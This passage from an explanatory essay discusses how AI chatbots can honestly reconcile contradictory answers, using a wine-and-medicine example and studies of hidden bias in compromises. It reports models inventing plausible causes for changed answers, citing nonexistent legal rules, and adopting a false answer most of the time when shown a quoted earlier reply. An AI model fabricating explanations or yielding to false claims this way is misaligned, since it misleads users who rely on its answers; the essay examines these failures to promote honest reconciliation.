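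Some answers that looked balanced still favoured one side. This was true of 35% of the responses that another model classified as compromises, and in the buyer and seller case, 62% favoured the buyer. These conflicts were between instructions rather than pieces of evidence, but an answer that blends two sources could also favour one of them, and a reader who sees only the finished compromise would find this hard to detect.

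The order and number of answers in a raw list of contradictions can influence users, even though the decision seems entirely theirs. The usual argument that such a list is no more neutral in its effects than a reconciled answer is that it leaves users to choose by preference. As described earlier, though, there is better evidence that people go with the majority or favour the answer they read first than that they pick the one they like.

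The objection and the reply are both partly right, because a conflict can raise the question of which answer the evidence supports and the separate question of what to do about it. If the evidence favours "not safe", the chatbot should say so, because presenting the two answers as equals would mislead the man. How much risk he accepts for a glass of wine is his decision. On whether fasting helps people with diabetes, honesty may require saying that neither side is clearly better supported. For a question such as whether people are fundamentally good, there may be no better-supported answer, and the chatbot should describe the main views without choosing one.

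### What an honest reconciliation must disclose

An honest reconciliation has to disclose four things: the conflict, its cause, the better-supported answer, and what would change that answer. For the man with the wine, it might read:

"I gave you two different answers about drinking wine with this medicine. The first was about another medicine with a similar name. The current leaflet for yours warns against alcohol, so the better-supported answer is that you shouldn't drink. You may want to check the name on your packet, because the answer could be different for another product."

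The first sentence keeps the new answer from looking as if it had never been in doubt. The second lets him see whether the explanation fits his case. The third gives a conclusion and the evidence for it, and the last gives him something he can check without the chatbot.

When an AI reconciles conflicting answers, the easiest part to get wrong is why they differed. If the cause was random word choice, the truthful explanation is "I don't know why my answers differed", perhaps with a note that repeated answers can vary. A model might instead invent a plausible story about a rule that changed. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law*, only about half of the legal rules that models cited from memory were correct, and the rest were the wrong rule or did not exist. An invented cause would break developers' honesty rules even if the final answer were right. A system should therefore attribute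 the conflict to a rule change only if it has found both the old rule and the new one.

The system should also give a reason to think the better-supported answer is true. Agreement among most of its answers is weak support, for the reasons given above, and the fact that the user objected is no support at all. If the system can't find a better reason, it should say that it can't settle the conflict.

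### Conflicts the model cannot see

A system can reconcile only the answers it has access to. A model usually can't access the answers it gave the same user in other conversations unless a memory feature carries information over, and it can't access the answers another company's chatbot gave. A user may therefore get a confident "safe" on Monday and a confident "not safe" in a new chat on Tuesday from a system that has no record of the contradiction.

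The user can paste in the earlier answer, but the model may not treat it as its own. Jeripity Venkata tested this by telling models "You said" followed by their earlier answer, and then giving them a sentence containing a false answer. GPT-5.5 adopted the false answer 98% of the time, the same rate as when it had given no earlier answer. It did so 84% of the time when its earlier answer was part of the actual conversation. Claude adopted the false answer 94% of the time when its earlier answer was quoted and 85% when it was part of the conversation.

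The model also can't verify that the pasted text is complete, or that it came from the source the user names. It should not apologize for an error it has no record of, or guess why another system gave a different answer. It can still compare the two claims by replying, "I can't see that conversation, but if the answer was that wine is safe, it conflicts with the leaflet."

A developer can catch some of these conflicts by having the system answer a question several times before it replies. This may show that another chat could give a different answer, but not what the user has already read. If the man doesn't mention Monday's answer, the chatbot he uses on Tuesday can't explain why the answer has changed.
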